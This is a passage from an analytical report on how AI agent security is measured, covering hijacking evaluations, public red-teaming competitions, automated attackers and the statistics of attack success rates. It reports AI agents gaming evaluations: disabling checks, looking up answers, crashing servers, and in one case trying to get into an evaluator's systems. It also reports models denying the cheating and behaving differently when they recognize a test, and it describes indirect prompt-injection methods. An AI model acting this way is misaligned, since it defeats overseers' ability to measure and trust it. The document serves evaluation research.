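In January 2025 CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, published tests of an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tests used AgentDojo, a free test framework from researchers at ETH Zurich that simulates office work, travel booking, messaging and banking. In each scenario, the user gives the agent a legitimate task, and the agent then encounters an attack meant to make it carry out a malicious one. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task.

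The best of the known attacks included in AgentDojo succeeded 11 percent of the time. CAISI and red teamers from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random selection of the office tasks and tested them on office tasks they had held back. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the best new attack succeeded 81 percent of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which the team had not used to develop them.

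The model was the same in both tests, so the whole increase came from the attackers. A laboratory that ran only the standard attacks would have followed the procedure correctly and reported 11 percent. It could also have truthfully reported that this version of the model resisted those attacks much better than the previous one. A customer could not have learned from either finding what a few skilled people could do to the agent.

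CAISI also repeated its attacks, since one that fails once may work the next time. With 25 attempts at each of five malicious tasks, the average success rate rose from 57 to 80 percent. If every attempt had the same independent 57 percent chance, almost every attack would have worked at least once, so the tasks must have differed greatly in difficulty, as CAISI's breakdown by task confirms. They also differed in potential harm. One task was to send a harmless email to a stranger, and another, which often succeeded, was to download and run a malicious program.

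CAISI's staff spent several days fixing bugs in AgentDojo's scenarios and adding more dangerous tasks, such as stealing all of a user's files. They then published their improvements. Any laboratory can now run the same scenarios, but it still has to find its own team to write new attacks.

### Two public competitions

A small government team can try only so many ideas. Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, pays the public to attack AI models on a website called the Arena. AISI and several AI companies sponsored a month-long competition there in March and April 2025, which Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, describe. A second competition, late that year, was the subject of a study on which CAISI and AISI both worked, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*

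| | Spring 2025 competition | Competition in the 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| AI models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | 1.8 million | About 272,000 |
| Successful attacks | Over 60,000 | 8,648 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| What counted as success | The agent broke its rules | The agent did something harmful, usually without revealing it to the user |

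Participants successfully attacked every model in both competitions. In the first, every model failed in every kind of task. Participants could either talk to the agent directly or hide instructions in material it would read, and the hidden instructions worked nearly five times as often. Gray Swan reported attack success rates of 1.47 to 6.49 percent, depending on the model.

In the second competition, the rates ranged from 0.5 percent of attempts for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants broke Gemini in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and Opus in 13. (Another four scenarios belonged to a trial round.)

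The lowest attack success rate fell from 1.47 percent in the first competition to 0.5 percent in the second. But the second competition gave attackers only one turn, usually required them to conceal the attack, and attracted a different group of people, so the two rates don't show how much the safety of the best agents changed.

### Attacks on strong models break weak ones

After the second competition, Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 of the successful attacks and ran each of them against all the models. How well an attack worked on a new target depended heavily on which model it had originally broken:

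| Attacks that had originally broken | Success against Claude Opus 4.5 | Success against other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | (original target) | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 10% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 1–5% | Over 10% on every one |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

Attacks that had broken the most robust model worked on most of the others, but attacks that had broken Qwen, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports the same pattern for the earlier competition.

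Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack that overcomes strong safety training exploits a more basic weakness, which other models share. The attackers' skill may also be part of the explanation, since anyone who could break Opus was probably among the best participants and would write good attacks against any model. Comparing attacks that the same person wrote for a strong and a weak model would help separate the two explanations. The sample is also small, with only 44 attacks that broke Opus.

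Whatever the cause, this is a problem for anyone building a standard library of attacks. Opus would get a perfect score against a library of attacks that had broken Qwen, but more than a tenth of the attacks that had broken Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed against it. The ranking of the weaker models can also change. Gemini 2.5 Pro was easily the most vulnerable model in the competition, but Qwen3 VL and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier did worse when every model faced the same library. An institute should therefore collect attacks that have broken the most robust models available. It would then have to exclude those models from the comparison, because every attack in the library would already be known to work on them.

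When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks against the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again, but many did not. The competition judged each attack only once per model, so some successes were partly luck, and some failed attacks might have worked on another try.

### Why old attacks have to be replaced

A library of attacks also becomes outdated. The rerun included Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the competition. It was vulnerable to 16 percent of the attacks, compared with 45 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google had probably made progress, but the comparison favours the newer model because participants had spent weeks looking for the older model's weaknesses and nobody had written an attack for Gemini 3 Pro. CAISI's results of 11 and 81 percent show that a model can do well against old attacks and badly against new ones.

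Old attacks sometimes keep working. Zou and colleagues made a benchmark from 4,700 attacks in the spring 2025 competition and tried it on two models that had not been in the competition. With 10 to 100 attempts per task, the attacks succeeded on nearly all the tasks for most models, including those two. But nobody can predict how long a particular set of attacks will keep working, and publishing the set lets developers train against it.

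Competition organizers therefore plan regular new rounds. Dziemian and colleagues said they would try to update their results every quarter with new scenarios and the latest models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI company Reflection lists rounds in late 2025, early 2026, April, June, July and August. Andy Zou of Gray Swan argues in a talk that fixed tests give "a false sense of security" (Zou, in *Current State of AI Agent Security*). Gray Swan has an interest in this view because it sells an alternative to fixed tests, but CAISI reached much the same conclusion from its own experiments. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* calls security evaluations "a continuously moving target".

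New rounds keep the attacks current but make it hard to compare results over time. In Gray Swan's round of November 16 to 27, 2026, attack success rates ranged from 0.3 percent against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 percent against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, according to the company's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. These figures alone are not enough to tell whether the best models had improved since the round with Opus 4.5. Organizers could include one or two old models in every round, as speech researchers reran their old systems on new calls. If attackers break an old model twice as often as before, either they have improved or the scenarios have become easier.

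The pool of attackers is changing too. When the Arena opened in September 2024, its targets were mostly chatbots, and clever participants could usually break the best of them within about a day. Setting up an attack on an agent takes more technical skill. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it, according to Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson. The company offered $300,000 in prizes for its largest competition, in October 2026. If good attackers become scarce, success rates could fall without any improvement in the models.

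### What the organizers can hold constant

A competition can specify much of the procedure. In the 2026 study, every participant in a scenario saw the same conversation, knew exactly what harmful action to cause, and could insert text in one place. The website gave the models false names that differed for each participant and made the default choice of model effectively random. This kept people from attacking a model just because it was famous.

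Results depend strongly on what attackers know and which defenses are on. Dziemian and colleagues gave attackers more information than they would normally have, and asked vendors to turn off the separate filters that some of them put around their models. Fredrikson told Kahn that all the models on the public Arena in October 2026 had their guardrails on. Success rates from the two competitions can't be compared without adjusting for the filters, and nobody has published a reliable figure for that adjustment.

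*What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Willison, 2026) describes an informal challenge in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to extract a secret from an AI assistant by emailing it. None of the 6,000 attempts succeeded. If they had succeeded at the 0.5 percent rate of attacks on Opus 4.5 in the competition, there would have been about 30 successes. But the assistant used the newer Opus 4.6 and was explicitly instructed not to reveal secrets in response to anything in an email. The challenge also tested only one scenario, and in 24 of the competition's 37 scenarios no attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded. The two results are therefore compatible, but either one alone would give a misleading idea of how safe such agents are.

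Judging is easier to standardize, though the choice of rule matters. In most scenarios of the 2026 study, a program first checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. An AI judge then scored the agent's final message from 0 to 10 on points such as whether it hid the attack from the user, and the attack had to score above 7 on each. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 16 percent of attempts passed the first check, and about 53 percent of those passed the second:

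0.16 × 0.53 ≈ 8.5 percent

For Opus 4.5, only about 24 percent of the attacks that passed the first check also passed the second, so its rate without the second check would have been about 2 percent (0.5 ÷ 0.24). Gemini was about 8 times as vulnerable as Opus by the first check alone and 17 times as vulnerable with both checks. The organizers took the threshold of 7 from earlier competitions and did not test whether it suited this one. The spring 2025 competition also used AI judges, but participants could appeal to human experts from the British and American institutes, a process similar to the appeals Kelsey wanted for voting machines.

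Prizes are easier to specify than their effects on participants' behaviour are to control. The spring competition rewarded the total number of successful attacks, speed, and being first to break a model. Rewarding the total encourages participants to attack weak models, while rewarding the first break encourages them to try strong ones. OpenAI's o3 also joined the competition late, after participants had had weeks of practice, and Zou and colleagues warn that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks on it.

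### A few people find most of the flaws

Organizers can't make participants equally skilled. In the November 2026 round, 4,508 people took part and only 1,179 broke a model. Dziemian and colleagues found that a small number of skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results. One person contributed 63 very similar attacks that together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. If that person had not taken part, several models would have looked safer.

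Qualifications don't seem to reliably identify skilled testers. The best performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne, whom NIST's 2007 proposal for voting machines would have excluded because it required seven years of relevant experience. Gray Swan now offers training certificates and invites its top performers to work on commercial tests. Selecting testers by their results, as Humane Intelligence did in 2024, would still leave large differences between them.

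The concentration of skill also makes the published error bars too narrow. For agents that used ordinary software tools, Dziemian and colleagues report a success rate of 4.82 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 4.68 to 4.96. An interval that narrow is what about 90,000 independent attempts would give. But attempts by the same person are alike, and this increases the variance by a factor of

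1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of attempts per person and ρ is the correlation between two attempts by the same person. Suppose 400 people made 225 attempts each, and ρ was only 0.02. The variance would be about 5.5 times as large, and the margin of error would grow from 0.14 to 0.33 percentage points. It would be larger still if a few people made most of the attempts.

Repeated attacks are a related problem, because the organizers removed duplicates only if the text was identical, so changing one word made an attack count as new. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, points out that a larger set of attacks may be the same attack repeated. Counting distinct methods would be more informative, but it would require a counting rule, and there was none for the 139 methods found in 2024.

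Dziemian and colleagues argue that the differences between models are still real. Most models attracted between 130 and 160 attackers, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, and the models' ranking stayed fairly stable throughout. This is convincing for large gaps, such as the one between 0.5 and 8.5 percent, but less so for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, at 1.0 and 1.3 percent, because one inventive attacker could have reversed their order.

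A direct test of reproducibility would be to split the participants at random into two groups that can't share attacks and see whether both produce the same ranking. With hundreds of participants and no need for extra prize money, this would be cheap. None of the published results include such a test.

### An automated attacker as a reference instrument

An institute could avoid differences between human attackers by having every laboratory use the same attacking program. It would specify the version, the settings and the number of attempts. Results would still vary by chance, but running more attempts would reduce that variation, whereas it can't remove a difference in skill between two human teams. The program would then be a reference instrument, like a thermometer that every laboratory buys from the same maker.

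AI companies have already used one such program, Gray Swan's Shade, to test their most advanced models. In July 2026 OpenAI announced an attacker that it had trained through self-play, in which AI systems improve by competing with each other. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) explains that the company built the attacker because human red teaming could not keep up and its latest models already scored near the maximum on the usual robustness tests.

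OpenAI uses GPT-Red to find weaknesses so that it can fix them before release. That is good for its customers, but a developer with a copy of a reference attacker could do the same, training its model until the attacker stopped succeeding. The model would probably become somewhat safer against other attackers too, but its score would improve much more than its real security. This is vendor overfitting again, and it would be worse than with face recognition because the developer could generate as many practice attacks as it liked. Zorz also reports research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack.

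Keeping the program secret would help less than keeping NIST's photographs secret does, because the developers' servers would usually receive every attack. An institute might use each version of the program only once, on all the models at once, and then publish it. It could also run two attackers, one public and one secret, that do about equally well on older models. If a new model resists the public attacker but the secret one often succeeds, the developer has probably trained the model against the public one.

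Fairness is another difficulty. Zou and colleagues found that models from the same developer tend to have similar weaknesses, so an attacker trained against one company's models would probably be better at breaking that company's next model than a rival's. Laboratories using this attacker would all get the same result, but it would be biased against that company.

For these reasons, an automated attacker is best at detecting change, such as whether an update has made an agent more vulnerable. To find out how secure the agent is, an institute would still need people to try new attacks. It could also use their results to decide when the automated attacker had become too weak to be useful.

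### Agents that cheat on the test

In all these tests the agent is the target. When an agent has to complete a difficult task itself, for example as an automated attacker, it can also interfere with the measurement. In December 2025 NIST published the results of a search through CAISI's old test records for cheating, which it defined as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluators have set it up. The search found these rates:

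| Test | What some agents did | Share of records where cheating produced a solution |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (security puzzles) | Looked up the answers online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | Looked up newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled the checks on their work | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (exploiting known flaws) | Crashed the server by other means | 4.8% |

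These are minimum rates, because the search may have missed some cases. The last example matters most for attack testing. The agent was supposed to exploit a particular flaw, but the scoring program checked only the outcome, so an agent that overwhelmed the server with traffic got credit for a skill it had not shown. A human attacker would be entitled to use that shortcut, but it doesn't test the intended skill.

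CAISI could not read every record by hand, so it gave each one to several AI reviewers, along with a list of known tricks and the intended solution, according to its *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025). Each reviewer rated its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported the cases with an average rating of at least 5.

Some of the remedies are work that measurement institutes do well. The old rules for CVE-Bench forbade agents to look up further information about the flaw, although CAISI thought it reasonable for them to download the program's source code. The new rules allow that download, forbid looking up ready-made attacks, and count crashing the server by other means as a failure. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* also reports that CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it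 without. The benchmark's documentation did not specify either, and CAISI discovered the difference only by reading the other evaluators' published records.

Such a difference can be large. NIST's *AI models can cheat on evaluations* cites the testing company Scale AI, which found that models' scores on some benchmarks fell by about 15 percent when it blocked a website that hosted the answers. Two laboratories could therefore use the same questions, model and scoring program and still get different scores because one left the internet connected.

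Britain's AISI later checked its own cybersecurity tests for attempts to cheat, whether or not they succeeded. All five models it examined tried to cheat, and GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1 percent of cases, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. In one test that AISI had accidentally made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems, setting off a security alert.

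Asking the models whether they had cheated was not a reliable check. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that they did not consistently admit it, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating either. AISI reads its records by hand before publishing a capability result, which takes time and may become harder as models find subtler tricks. Cheating significantly affected one evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an independent testing organization.

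The evidence on whether more capable models cheat more is mixed. AISI found no clear trend and thinks the way a company trains its models matters more. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, whom NIST cites, gave models tasks that could not be solved honestly and found that more capable models generally cheated more. The two studies used different tasks, and the second gave models a much stronger incentive to cheat.

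### Models that recognize a test

A language model, unlike a voting machine, can often distinguish a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models records of AI conversations and tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were from tests. The models' AUC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. NIST used the same measure for its detectors of machine-written text. The newest model from each of the three big American developers scored higher than its predecessors.

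These scores depend partly on how researchers ask, since questions that worked well with one model could do little better than chance with another. They also depended on which AI model produced the real-use records, because all the models tended to judge Claude's work as more like real use. Li and colleagues corrected for both effects, but other laboratories would have to make the same corrections to get comparable results.

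There is some evidence that models notice tests unprompted and that noticing changes their behaviour, though neither follows from being able to recognize a test when asked. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 20 percent of cases early in its training and 80 percent later. They also cite several experiments in which researchers altered the internal signals linked to this recognition and the models' safety-related behaviour changed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess one advanced model because the model referred to being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

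In hijacking tests, the error could make the attack success rate too low or too high. An agent that recognizes a simulated shop might be unusually suspicious of the text it reads there, which would lower the rate, or it might treat the harm as imaginary and comply, which would raise it. In the 2026 study, attacks succeeded in 2.5 percent of attempts in coding scenarios, which the organizers had built from records of real work, and in 4.8 percent in the more artificial tool-use scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the realistic scenarios were closer to what the models had seen in safety training. The models' recognition of the artificial scenarios might also have affected the results, but the tasks were different too, so the figures don't show whether it did. An institute could find out more by running the same attacks on a realistic and an obviously artificial version of each scenario.

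## What an attack success rate measures

CAISI's best new attack on one AI agent succeeded 81 percent of the time, while only 0.3 percent of attempts succeeded against the most resistant model in Gray Swan's November 2026 competition. Both figures are attack success rates, but the difference between them is very weak evidence about which system is safer. *Comparison requires valid measurement*, by six researchers at Microsoft (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), explains when such a comparison makes sense.

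### The quantity behind the number

They start with the example of a medical trial. Suppose 65 percent of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40 percent on the old one. These percentages describe the patients in the trial. The claim that the new treatment is better is about future patients, and the percentages only estimate how those patients would do. If the researchers had followed one group for two years and the other for three, the comparison would be worthless however many patients they enrolled.

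An attack success rate is an estimate too. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, three things define the probability it estimates:

- the success criteria, which state exactly what the system must do for an attack to count;
- the distribution of attack goals, meaning what the attackers want from the system and how common each goal is;
- the conditions, such as the attackers' access, information and resources.

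Evaluators also need a rule for combining several attempts at one goal into a single verdict. Two rates are comparable if the probabilities they estimate are comparable and each rate is a valid measurement of its own probability. Chouldechova and colleagues call the first requirement conceptual coherence. Adding error bars to the rates doesn't satisfy either requirement.

Test conditions alone can greatly change an attack success rate. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed all 200 times in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, with extended reasoning turned on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. Over 200 attempts, the success rate rose to 78.6 percent, or 57.1 percent with extra safeguards. A buyer who asks for the model's attack success rate could get any of these figures as a truthful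 answer.

Badly chosen goals can make a rate meaningless. One widely cited study tested models on 160 supposedly harmful requests and reported success rates above 80 percent for political activities on two OpenAI models. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten political requests against OpenAI's usage policy. They found that answering one would clearly have broken the policy, answering two would clearly have been acceptable, and the other seven were borderline. Several only asked whether the model was able to do something, so a model might have answered them all without doing anything wrong.

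The same study compared success rates between categories of harm. That is risky even with better requests, because nobody has shown that the requests in each category are equally difficult. A higher rate for adult content than for hate speech could mean that the adult content requests were easier.

Using the same procedure everywhere is neither sufficient nor necessary for a measurement institute to get comparable results. When vendors overfit to a test, the meaning of a score can change even though the procedure stays the same. Evaluators who test a chatbot for toxic speech in Canada need different test items in English and French, but the two results can still be comparable if both tests use the same definition of toxic speech.

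### One percent or 63 percent

An attack success rate depends on the choice of denominator. Anthropic gave its own attacking program 100 attempts in each test environment, and 1.4 percent of all attacks worked against Claude Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards in a web browser. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan benchmark in which strong attacks on the same model succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63 percent with 100. The attackers and settings also differed, but much of the gap between 1.4 and 63 percent probably comes from counting individual attacks in one case and goals broken within 100 attempts in the other.

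If each attempt at a goal has an independent 1 percent chance of success, 100 attempts break the goal 63 percent of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). But goals differ, and the average success rate of a single attempt doesn't show how much. In each column of this invented example, one attempt per goal succeeds 1 percent of the time on average:

| Attempts per goal | Every goal yields to 1% of attempts | 10% of goals yield to 10% of attempts, the rest never | 1% of goals always yield, the rest never |
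|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 6.5% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 10% | 1% |

A laboratory that makes one attempt per goal can't tell these systems apart, but an attacker with a thousand attempts would get everything from the first and almost nothing from the third. The real figures for Opus 4.5 lie in between. If all the goals had been equally vulnerable, a 4.7 percent chance per attempt would have produced a success rate of 38 percent after ten attempts and 99 percent after 100. The actual rates were 33.6 and 63 percent, which suggests that some goals were much harder than others.

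Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use this spread to predict the effect of more attempts. They assume that the goals' success probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For large numbers of attempts, the share of goals still unbroken after N attempts is then approximately

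unbroken after N = unbroken after n × (n ÷ N)^α

where α depends on how many goals almost never yield. With 37 percent unbroken after 100 attempts, an α of 0.3 would leave about 19 percent unbroken after 1,000, and an α of 0.6 would leave about 9 percent. Predicting from 100 attempts to 1,000 in this way, Feng and colleagues had an average error of less than two percentage points, against 12 for a simpler method. This could save a laboratory a lot of money. However, the formula implies that enough attempts will break every goal, so it would be wrong for a system like the third one in the table.

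Rankings can also reverse as the number of attempts grows. In one of their tests, an attack method that trailed after one attempt led by the fifteenth. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, saw a reversal when they changed both the number of attempts and the way one method organized its search. That method went from leading another by 64 to 32 percent to trailing it by 16 to 66 percent.

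### How much of an attack is just repetition?

Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published comparison in which a new method scored 89 percent and an older one 31 percent. The new method had 392 attempts at each goal, and the older one had a single attempt. Even if each attempt had only a 1 percent chance of success, at least one of 392 independent attempts would succeed 98 percent of the time. The gap in scores therefore doesn't show that the new method was better.

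The new method varied the settings that control how randomly a model chooses its words. To test whether the settings mattered, the researchers put 100 requests to a Llama 2 model and collected 49 responses to each at each setting. The success rate of a single response stayed at about 20 percent for nearly all settings. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose as the settings became more random. Randomness made many requests less likely to succeed, but it also raised others from almost no chance to a small one, which could produce a success within 49 attempts.

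Chouldechova and colleagues then tried plain repetition as an attack on another Llama 2 model. An earlier study of that model had reported that 31 percent of unaltered requests succeeded with one response each, and that the best of 17 attack methods reached 88 percent with about 50 attempts. They repeated the unaltered requests 50 times at a very random sampling setting and got 83 percent. They used a different automated judge, so the 83 and 88 percent figures aren't strictly comparable, but the result is a strong reason to include plain repetition, with the same number of attempts, in any test of an attack method.

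Some researchers count more strictly. *The Great Pretender* (2026) points out that requiring an attack to work again when repeated can sharply lower the reported rate without any change in the attack. For example, an attack that works 80 percent of the time will work ten times in a row only 11 percent of the time. A strict rule suits a buyer who wants to know whether an attack is dependable, but it is less suited to judging the risk from a thief, who may need to succeed only once.

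### When the judge is wrong

Attack tests often produce far too many responses for people to read, so evaluators use an automated judge, which may be a list of refusal phrases, a classifier or another language model. Its mistakes shift the result in a predictable way. If t is the share of real successes that the judge counts, and f is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes, then on average

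measured rate = t × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, half of all attacks succeed against each of two systems. The judge is right about 80 percent of each system's responses, yet it reports an attack success rate of 46 percent for the first and 60 percent for the second. For the first system, it catches 76 percent of the real successes and wrongly counts 16 percent of the failures as successes. For the second, those figures are 90 and 30 percent. A laboratory that checked only the judge's overall accuracy would not notice the problem.

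When attacks rarely succeed, false alarms matter most. Suppose the true success rate is 1 percent, and the judge catches 90 percent of successes but wrongly counts 2 percent of failures as successes. The measured rate will be about 2.9 percent, and more than two-thirds of the reported successes will be mistakes.

Sampling each request repeatedly magnifies the effect of a judge's errors. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless responses, its mistakes are independent, and a request counts as broken if any response to it is flagged. If each request gets 100 responses, all harmless, the judge will still count about 63 percent of the requests as broken. Nguyen and colleagues put 50 unaltered requests to a model 100 times each. The success rate was 100 percent when judged by matching refusal phrases, 50 percent when judged by a language model with detailed scoring instructions, and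 about 42 percent by one author's informal reading. Some of the responses without a refusal phrase were incoherent. With only one response per request, all the automated judges had given the same model a rate of zero.

In the same study, one family of attacks that relied on translation scored 96.0 percent, the best of eight, when responses were checked for refusal phrases, but 2.7 percent, the worst, when the language model judged them. Of the 50 final responses from one target, 31 translated the request instead of answering it.

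Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, tested judges more carefully by giving eight of them the same 1,040 responses from two models. The measured rates ranged from 1.9 to 7.7 percent:

| Judge | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher, following written rules | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 3.5% | 7.7% |

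A laboratory using the HarmBench classifier would have rated Llama 2 the weaker model, while one using OpenAI's tool would have rated Llama 3 weaker. The gap under HarmBench could be chance, but the gap under OpenAI's tool probably isn't. OpenAI's tool often flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or other weapons, while the HarmBench classifier missed many fake news stories and reviews. The human judgements come from one person, so they are a reference point rather than ground truth. In NIST's ARIA pilot, human annotators were also often unable to decide.

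Judges sometimes disagree because they define harm differently. If a model answers a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates, one judge may count it as a success because the model complied, and another may not because nobody would believe the story. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found that only five developed their own definition of harm. Another 23 gave none, and most of the rest relied on earlier work or on whatever the judge had learned. The success rate also depends on the cutoff. With one judge that scored harm from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 and above gave a rate of 4.6 percent, and counting only scores of 5 gave 1.3 percent.

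A laboratory can correct for known errors by solving the equation for the true rate:

true rate = (measured rate − f) ÷ (t − f)

In the example above, (2.88 − 2) ÷ (90 − 2) gives back 1 percent. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, estimate t and f from a sample that people have also labelled, and widen the error bars to allow for the uncertainty in both estimates. The widening matters because running an automated judge on more responses narrows ordinary error bars without making the judge more accurate. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), nominal 90 percent intervals that ignored substantial judge errors never contained the true value.

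The correction is hard to use at low success rates. Measuring a false alarm rate of 2 percent to within half a point takes about 3,000 hand-labelled failures, and an error of half a point is still half the true rate in the example. The correction also works only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rate on the labelled sample as in the test. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend checking the judge's errors separately for each system and each method of attack. They cite one case in which two judges ranked the same two models in opposite orders. A rule-based judge put the attack success rate at 40 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 24 percent for Claude Haiku, while a ChatGPT judge put it at 36 percent for Sonnet and 64 percent for Haiku.

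### What a clean result proves

Suppose a laboratory attacks a system n times and nothing works. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much this should change anyone's mind. Take two possibilities: the system is unsafe and fails in 1 percent of trials, or it is acceptable and fails in 0.5 percent. The chance of n clean trials in a row is 0.99ⁿ for the unsafe system and 0.995ⁿ for the acceptable one. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio:

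Λ = (0.99 ÷ 0.995)ⁿ

The odds that the system is unsafe after the test are the odds before it multiplied by Λ. To cut them by a factor of k, the laboratory needs

n = ln(1/k) ÷ ln(0.99 ÷ 0.995)

clean trials, which is 138 for a factor of two and 458 for a factor of ten. An evaluator who began with even odds would still think, after 458 clean trials, that there was a 9 percent chance the system was unsafe. How large k should be depends on the stakes. If approving an unsafe system is 100 times as costly as delaying an acceptable one, and the odds start even, the evaluator needs a factor of 100, or 915 clean trials.

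For rarer failures, the number of trials grows in proportion:

| Failure rates to tell apart | Clean trials for a twofold change in odds | For a tenfold change |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 138 | 458 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 1,386 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 13,862 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% and 0.0005% | 138,629 | 460,514 |

AdvBench, a common list of 520 harmful requests, is large enough for the first row but far too small for the others. Kaur takes 100,000 independent trials as a practical limit. If the failure rate is below about one in 72,000, even 100,000 trials without a failure would not halve the odds. Such a rare failure could still matter, because at a rate of one in 100,000, attackers who made a million attempts would succeed about ten times. Kaur concludes that evaluators should stop asking for bigger benchmarks for such risks and look for other kinds of evidence. But nobody has good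 estimates of how often these failures occur, so it is unclear which risks are this rare.

Even when the number of trials looks manageable, an acceptable system may well fail at least once. If it fails in 0.5 percent of trials, a rule that allowed no failures in 458 trials would reject it about nine times out of ten. A rule based on the number of failures would be fairer. In 520 trials, the unsafe system would fail about five times on average and the acceptable one between two and three times, so seeing exactly one failure would make the odds that a system is acceptable about seven times higher. That failure would still prove that the system can fail, which may be all that matters if it involves helping someone make a nerve agent.

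A laboratory can make a simpler statement without choosing two rates. After n independent trials with no successful attacks, it can be 95 percent confident that the attack success rate is below roughly 3 ÷ n, or 0.57 percent for 520 trials. For the 6,000 emails that failed to get a secret out of Fernando Irarrázaval's assistant, the limit would be 0.05 percent. But as Willison wrote, those failed attempts provide "no guarantees" against somebody with a more sophisticated approach.

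Comparing two systems takes more trials than testing one. Kaur calculates that a laboratory needs about 3,700 trials of each system to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between failure rates of 1 and 0.5 percent. With AdvBench's 520 requests, the chance is about 23 percent.

### Attacks that work on everything

The same reasoning applies to a team of attackers if one trial means one whole campaign. Let q₁ be the chance that the campaign succeeds against an unsafe system and q₀ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. If n independent campaigns all fail, then

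Λ = [(1 − q₁) ÷ (1 − q₀)]ⁿ

Kaur illustrates this with invented rates:

| Procedure | Success on an unsafe system (q₁) | Success on an acceptable system (q₀) | Failed trials | Change in odds towards "acceptable" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of requests | 0.1% | 0.05% | 520 | 1.3 times |
| Campaign that discriminates well | 90% | 10% | 1 | 9 times |
| Campaign that discriminates badly | 90% | 85% | 5 | 7.6 times |
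| Campaign that doesn't discriminate | 90% | 90% | Any number | None |

One failed campaign of the second kind provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean trials with the fixed list. This is the best statistical argument for paying skilled attackers. But skill isn't enough, because the two campaigns that discriminate badly also beat unsafe systems 90 percent of the time. An attack success rate measured only on weak systems gives q₁ but not q₀.

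When a campaign succeeds, the likelihood ratio is q₁ ÷ q₀. A success with the second procedure multiplies the odds of "unsafe" against "acceptable" by nine, while a success with the third changes them by only 6 percent. Frank Padilla objected to attack tests for voting machines on the grounds that a good team with enough time will always find something. If so, q₁ and q₀ are both close to 1. The same was true in the public competitions, where participants broke every model. A verdict of "broken" is then uninformative, and a laboratory has to measure something that still varies, such as the time or number of attempts a break took. Common Criteria does this for smart cards by assigning points for effort.

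### Three assumptions that may fail

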